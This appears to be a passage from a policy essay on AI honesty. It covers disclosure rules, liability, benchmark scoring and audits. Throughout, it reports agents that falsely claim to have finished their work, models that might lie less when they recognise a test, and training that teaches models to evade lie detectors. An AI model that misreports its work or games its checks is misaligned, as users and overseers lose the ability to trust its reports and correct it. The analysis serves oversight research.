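Anthropic already publishes several pages of honesty results with its major models, so a disclosure rule would mostly affect developers that publish less. The main weakness of such a rule is that the developer chooses and runs the tests. Evans and colleagues warn in a footnote that dividing a model's falsehoods by its total number of claims would reward padding. A model that makes 10 false claims among 200 has a rate of 5 percent, but adding 800 obviously true claims would lower the rate to 1 percent. A developer could also drop a test on which its new model did badly. Regulators could prevent that by requiring developers to repeat the previous system card's tests in each new card, with separate figures for lies, evasions and explicitly honest answers.

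However, repeating the same tests makes it easier to train for them. In the Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt suspects that companies keep improving their scores on the few measures of alignment they have, without knowing how much of the improvement carries over to other work. He expects a real solution to need tests built from open-ended tasks that are very hard to check, and he thinks those tests will be difficult to construct.

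The state laws on critical safety incidents cover deception only when a model misleads its own developer and makes a catastrophe more likely. A wider reporting duty could include deception of customers, but reporting every case would be impractical. If a developer's agents did a million jobs a day and misreported 0.5 percent of them, the developer would have to file 5,000 reports a day. Developers could more manageably submit quarterly statistics, plus individual reports for serious cases, such as an agent that misled the staff who monitor other models.

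A count of incidents alone would favor developers that don't look for them. Suppose one company reads 100,000 transcripts and finds 200 deceptive reports, while another reads 1,000 and finds 5. The second company's agents deceive people two and a half times as often, but it has far fewer incidents to disclose. Companies would therefore also have to report how many transcripts they checked and how they chose them. Regulators could promise leniency for faults that a company finds and reports itself, as American aviation authorities do for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations.

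### A standard for what AI systems say

Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 to judge AI systems by their statements, regardless of the systems' reasons for making them. Their standard prohibits "negligent falsehoods". To identify one, evaluators would first ask whether the statement was unacceptably likely to be false, and they could use evidence that came to light later. They would then ask whether an AI system should have been able to tell, given the information it had and what AI could do at the time.

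One of their examples is a system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. The claim is negligent if nearly all other sales systems would have described the hats more truthfully or admitted that they did not know. Evaluators compare the system with others because judging it by its own abilities would let a company escape blame by using a system that seemed weak. The comparison fails if every seller's system exaggerates, so evaluators might have to build their own systems as a benchmark. The standard would become stricter as those systems improved.

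The coding agent that claimed to have converted a whole program would fail this test. It had access to files showing that half the work was missing, and other agents could have read them correctly. But Evans and colleagues would almost never require a system to volunteer information. An agent that described the half it had converted and did not mention the rest could still comply.

They suggest that users ask follow-up questions about such omissions, a method they call truthfulness amplification. A user might ask whether an independent reviewer would consider the last answer misleading, and a system that met the standard could not falsely say no. Evaluators could also require that a system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake, even if they could not require that it never make one. Greenblatt's agents may already come close to meeting this requirement, since they usually admitted when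 asked that their work was unfinished. The requirement seems achievable, but it would not help a programmer who had no reason to ask.

Two kinds of institution could apply the standard. A certifier would test a system before release, and an adjudicator would rule on statements that people challenged afterward. The adjudicator would see real conversations, which a certifier can only imitate. It could control costs by using software for most challenges and sending the uncertain ones to expert panels. A developer might submit one model for certification and sell another, and users could not easily tell. Evans and colleagues suggest occasional audits, with penalties that include losing the certificate.

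### Why AI might have to meet a higher standard than people

The law does not usually punish people for careless falsehoods unless they cause harm, and often not even then. Evans and colleagues argue that AI needs a stricter rule because the usual restraints on lying work poorly on machines. Many laws depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for an AI system. Concern for reputation may also fail to restrain the system. Spreading lies on a large scale normally takes helpers, any of whom might expose the scheme, but someone with enough computing power could use AI to do it alone.

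They also think that a strict rule would be less of a burden for AI than for people. AI systems might eventually avoid falsehoods more reliably than people can, and developers might build some that cannot lie even when their operators tell them to. Evaluators could record and check everything a system says, whereas doing this to a person would be intolerable surveillance. People's freedom to lie also protects their privacy and free speech, and an AI system has a weaker claim to that protection.

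Some falsehoods are useful, however. A system can tell stories if it makes clear that they are fiction. An assistant can keep a secret by declining to answer, but it must also decline when it has nothing to hide, or its refusal would give the secret away. White lies and undercover police work are harder to reconcile with the standard, and Evans and colleagues would consider narrow exceptions, such as one that requires a court order. They also accept that a successful standard could make the remaining falsehoods more dangerous, because people would rely on AI for more important decisions.

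### Who decides what is true

The most serious objection is that governments could define truth to suit themselves. Evans and colleagues also raise it, comparing the worst case to the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government might appoint friendly evaluators, whose early rulings could become precedents or shape the AI systems that make later rulings. Controls on AI might also spread to people, for example if everyone came to expect an AI assistant to vouch for what its owner said. China already combines rules on accuracy with rules on opinion, such as its requirement that AI output uphold "core socialist values".

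Evans and colleagues would let AI systems express almost any view with suitable caveats. For example, a system could suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They would also have evaluators rely more on evidence than on precedent, and would consider using several evaluating bodies or a decentralized one like Wikipedia. These safeguards would help where the government tolerated them, but a government that controlled the evaluators could decide which caveats were good enough.

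A rule that covered only what an AI system says about its own actions, such as whether it ran the tests or used a leaked answer, would reduce this danger, because few politicians would care how disputes over such statements were resolved. Evans and colleagues point out that statements a system makes about itself are hard to check without tools for looking inside it. That is true of statements about its beliefs and goals, but an agent's actions usually leave logs that could be used to settle most disputes. The narrower rule would give up most of the protection against propaganda that Evans and colleagues hoped for, but it would cover the coding agent.

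### From a duty of truth to liability for false reports

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) searched European Union law for an existing duty on companies to make their models truthful. They found only limited duties in particular sectors, such as science, education and archives. Their main concern is "careless speech", meaning confident answers with small errors, oversimplifications or bias that gradually degrade public knowledge. They propose a legal duty for developers to reduce careless speech by aligning models with the truth and drawing on more varied sources, through open and democratic processes.

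In a statement that the University of Oxford (2024) published with the paper, Wachter argued that current incentives favor limiting companies' liability and increasing their profits over making models more truthful. Her argument resembles the incentive claim but concerns accuracy more than honesty, since careless speech need not involve lying.

Wachter and colleagues also show why someone harmed by a false answer would struggle to win compensation. The European product liability rules, as drafted at the time, covered losses from death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. A bank that paid for half-converted software would not obviously qualify. A separate proposal on AI liability would have required claimants to prove that the company was at fault, that the fault led to the output, and that the output caused the damage. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would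 withdraw that proposal.

One promising precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete feature. When people typed the name of a company chairman, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology", and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing American defamation law can deal with language models, since a careless design can be as blameworthy as a person's careless mistake. It cites a lawsuit alleging that Meta's model falsely placed a man named Starbuck at the January 2021 Capitol riot and that Meta refused to correct the record.

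Defamation law protects the people a model talks about, so it doesn't help a programmer whose agent misreports its work. It could also encourage refusals. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) explains that models may rely on a "best guess" about people and things that rarely appear in their training data, while sounding authoritative. A developer that feared lawsuits could train its model to check such guesses more carefully, but making it refuse to discuss private individuals would be cheaper.

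Liability for an agent's false reports of its own actions would target honesty more directly. The customer would have to show that the report was false and that relying on it caused a loss. Evans and colleagues suggest holding the developer responsible if it did not build the system to be reliably truthful, and the business using the system responsible if it instructed the system to mislead. Neither would be at fault if the system reasonably relied on a bad outside source.

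Suppose each false report costs a customer $2,000, but customers trace only one loss in ten to the report that caused it. Even if every claim succeeded, the developer would pay an average of $200 per false report, so liability alone would give it no reason to spend more than that on preventing one. Courts could make up the difference by multiplying damages by ten, but in practice nobody would know what fraction of losses customers had traced.

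Developers might also respond by disclaiming responsibility in contracts, keeping fewer logs, or training agents to write reports too vague to be false. Customers would limit the vagueness somewhat, because constant caveats irritate them. To discourage developers from keeping too few logs, courts could presume that a disputed report was false if the developer failed to produce the record. The withdrawn European proposal included a similar presumption of fault for companies that did not disclose evidence, but only for high-risk systems.

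### Benchmarks that make guessing unprofitable

Benchmark makers could change developers' incentives without any new law. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model therefore loses nothing by guessing. Human raters make this worse when they prefer confident answers, because training then rewards a plausible made-up answer over "I don't know".

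*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper led by OpenAI researchers, proposes that benchmarks state a confidence target, t, in their instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, c, is greater than the target, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent and 9 points at 90 percent.

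Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions. The first guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 right, while the second answers "I don't know" to those 40.

| Scoring rule | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong answers | 70 | 60 |
| Confidence target of 75 percent | −20 | 60 |

The paper recommends adding this rule to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would leave the other benchmarks still rewarding guesses. One of its examples is SWE-bench, which marks software repairs as passing or failing. OpenAI said in February 2026 that a widely used version of SWE-bench was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, so benchmark makers would now have to apply the rule to newer tests. Under the rule, an agent that admitted it could not fix a fault would score higher than one that submitted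 a broken repair, whereas pass-or-fail grading gives both the same score.

The rule rewards calibration, which is different from being honest when lying would bring a benefit. It assumes that the grader knows the right answer, so a lie can never score higher than the truth. An agent whose user cannot check its work could gain by hiding a failure, and the benchmark does not train it to admit one. Evans and colleagues describe how a well-calibrated system could still deceive. It might assign 90 percent confidence to each of ten statements, nine of them clearly true and one that it knows to be false. Its confidence would match its accuracy exactly, and it could choose whichever false statement would do the most damage.

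A developer could also train a model to follow the confidence target in a benchmark's instructions but still guess for customers, who rarely state one. The studies of users found that people tend to prefer a false answer to no answer.

### What an audit with unseen tests could find

Auditors can prevent developers from training on the tests by keeping the tests secret and replacing them after each use. The auditors' chance of catching a dishonest model then depends on how often it lies, how many tests they run, and how often they recognize a lie.

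Suppose a model lies in 1 percent of cases. The chance that it tells no lies in 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so an auditor who recognizes every lie has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If the auditor recognizes only one lie in five, each test has a 0.2 percent chance of catching a lie. The chance of catching at least one in 300 tests falls to 45 percent, and the auditor would need about 1,500 tests to get back to 95 percent.

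Reviewers could plausibly miss most lies that are omissions in long reports. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if he did not tell them what kind to look for.

False alarms are also a problem. If the auditor wrongly flags 1 percent of honest replies, it will make about three false accusations in 300 tests. The model tells about three lies in those tests and the auditor recognizes a fifth of them, so the auditor will make fewer than one correct accusation on average. It would need to recheck each accusation carefully before publishing it.

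Developers could take advantage of these odds by hiring several auditors and publishing only the best result. A model that lies in 1 percent of cases has a 55 percent chance of getting a clean report from an auditor who recognizes one lie in five. With three such auditors working separately, the chance of at least one clean report would be about 91 percent. Regulators could prevent this by choosing the auditor themselves or requiring developers to publish every audit.

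The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the audit as in normal use. If the model recognized the tests and lied half as often in them, the 45 percent would fall to about 26 percent. Evans and colleagues also suggest checking the first few hundred real conversations after release, with users' consent. This evidence would be more realistic, but an auditor would often lack the answer key that a designed test provides.

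### How training against a lie detector could backfire

If an auditor used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, developers would have a reason to train their models to pass it. Wang and colleagues left open whether such training would reduce lies or only hide them.

Such training could mislead a developer. Suppose a model tells 100 lies in 1,000 replies and the detector catches 80 of them. Training against the detector changes 72 of those 80 replies, but only 36 become honest. The other 36 become lies that the detector misses.

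| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lies the detector catches | 80 | 8 |
| Lies it misses | 20 | 56 |
| All lies | 100 | 64 |

Detected lies have fallen by 90 percent, but actual lies have fallen by only 36 percent. The figures differ because the detector used to catch four lies in five and now catches one in eight. The model is more honest, but outsiders are less able to tell when it lies.

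One precaution is to train with one detector and audit with another that the developer never uses, but this may not be enough. Greenblatt had the impression that AI reviewers judged a project somewhat less well when the agents working on it had already used a different review process to guide their work. If working to satisfy one checker also weakens others, the audit detector would gradually become less reliable. His impression comes from ordinary work with AI reviewers, so experiments on lie detectors would be much better evidence.

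### Government contracts, prizes and grants

American agencies already have to buy "truth-seeking" models, but suppliers can comply by submitting documents that reveal little about honesty. An agency could instead test competing AI agents before signing a contract, perhaps by giving them some impossible tasks and comparing their reports with their logs. The contract could reduce payment if the chosen agent's false claims of completion exceeded an agreed rate in a sample of later jobs.

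A supplier might sell the government a more honest version of its model than other customers get. The agency would still get what it paid for, and other customers would have evidence that the developer could do better. It would be worse if the supplier trained a model to recognize the agency's trials, so officials would have to keep changing the trials. They would also have to limit the honesty condition to checkable statements about the agent's own work, since a broad truthfulness clause could let them cancel a contract because they disliked a model's politics.

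Private companies could set similar conditions. Evans and colleagues suggest that an app store might admit only certified systems, which would protect customers who never look for a certificate. The store's owner would do this only if they saw an advantage in it.

Prizes and grants would reward research directly, including research by people who don't work for a developer. A foundation could train several models to hide goals, give some of them to researchers, and offer a prize for the method that worked best on the rest. This would target the setting where Wang and colleagues made the least progress. However, entrants might develop methods that work only on models deliberately trained to hide goals, and judges can reward only what they can measure. Grants are better for early research on questions that nobody yet knows how to test.

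Donors also risk paying for work that companies would have done anyway. Greenblatt advises safety researchers to focus on cases that are very hard to check, because developers already have commercial reasons to fix ordinary faults in software work. He also considers fixing those faults harmful in one respect, because it would help AI companies make more money and so speed up AI progress.

Companies might also reward one another. In the model by Han and colleagues, a company can help a rival that behaved safely in the last round, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, or it can slow an unsafe rival by reporting it or refusing to cooperate. Either choice also slows the company that makes it. An AI developer could share its honesty-training methods only with rivals that published full test results. But Han and colleagues assume that each company can see whether its rival was safe, and developers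 cannot easily see how honest a rival's unreleased models are.

### The case for leaving priorities as they are

The best reason to keep current priorities is that preventing misuse may save far more lives than honesty work. Suppose a team of ten experts reduces the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in 10,000, saving an average of ten lives a year. If a new honesty rule moved those experts to checking whether agents had finished their software, the public would probably be worse off, even if the rule worked as intended.

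Waiting also has practical advantages. Customers already push developers to fix the dishonesty they notice, and several measures of it have improved. Tests for subtler kinds are still immature, so a rule written now could direct years of effort toward a poor measure or teach models to hide their lies. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can be slow to change and that established companies may lobby to keep rules that burden new competitors. A rule that is expensive to follow and easy to evade also puts the companies that comply at a disadvantage.

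This argument is strong against a costly general duty of truth but weaker against proposals that need few experts, such as changing how benchmarks score wrong answers or publishing tests that a developer already runs. It also treats preventing misuse and improving honesty as separate tasks, although a developer that uses AI agents to search for signs of an attack needs those agents to report honestly.

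Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 for acting early because the first standards may last for decades and because few powerful groups had a stake in them yet. The second reason is much weaker now that large companies sell AI agents and governments have begun to regulate them. The first could also be a reason to wait, since a bad standard might last for decades too.

A developer could do more honesty work without shrinking its misuse team by taking the staff and computing time from capability research. The multitask model left out this possibility because it included only two kinds of safety work. Greenblatt thinks it is promising to press companies to move some effort from improving capabilities to reducing sloppy and misleading work. Customers, investors, employees and regulators could all apply this pressure.

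Regulators would find it hard to tell whether a company had complied with a requirement to assign researchers to honesty. Companies do not publish how they divide their researchers, and a project that makes agents finish more of their work could count as either honesty or capability research. A company could therefore relabel work it had already planned as honesty research.
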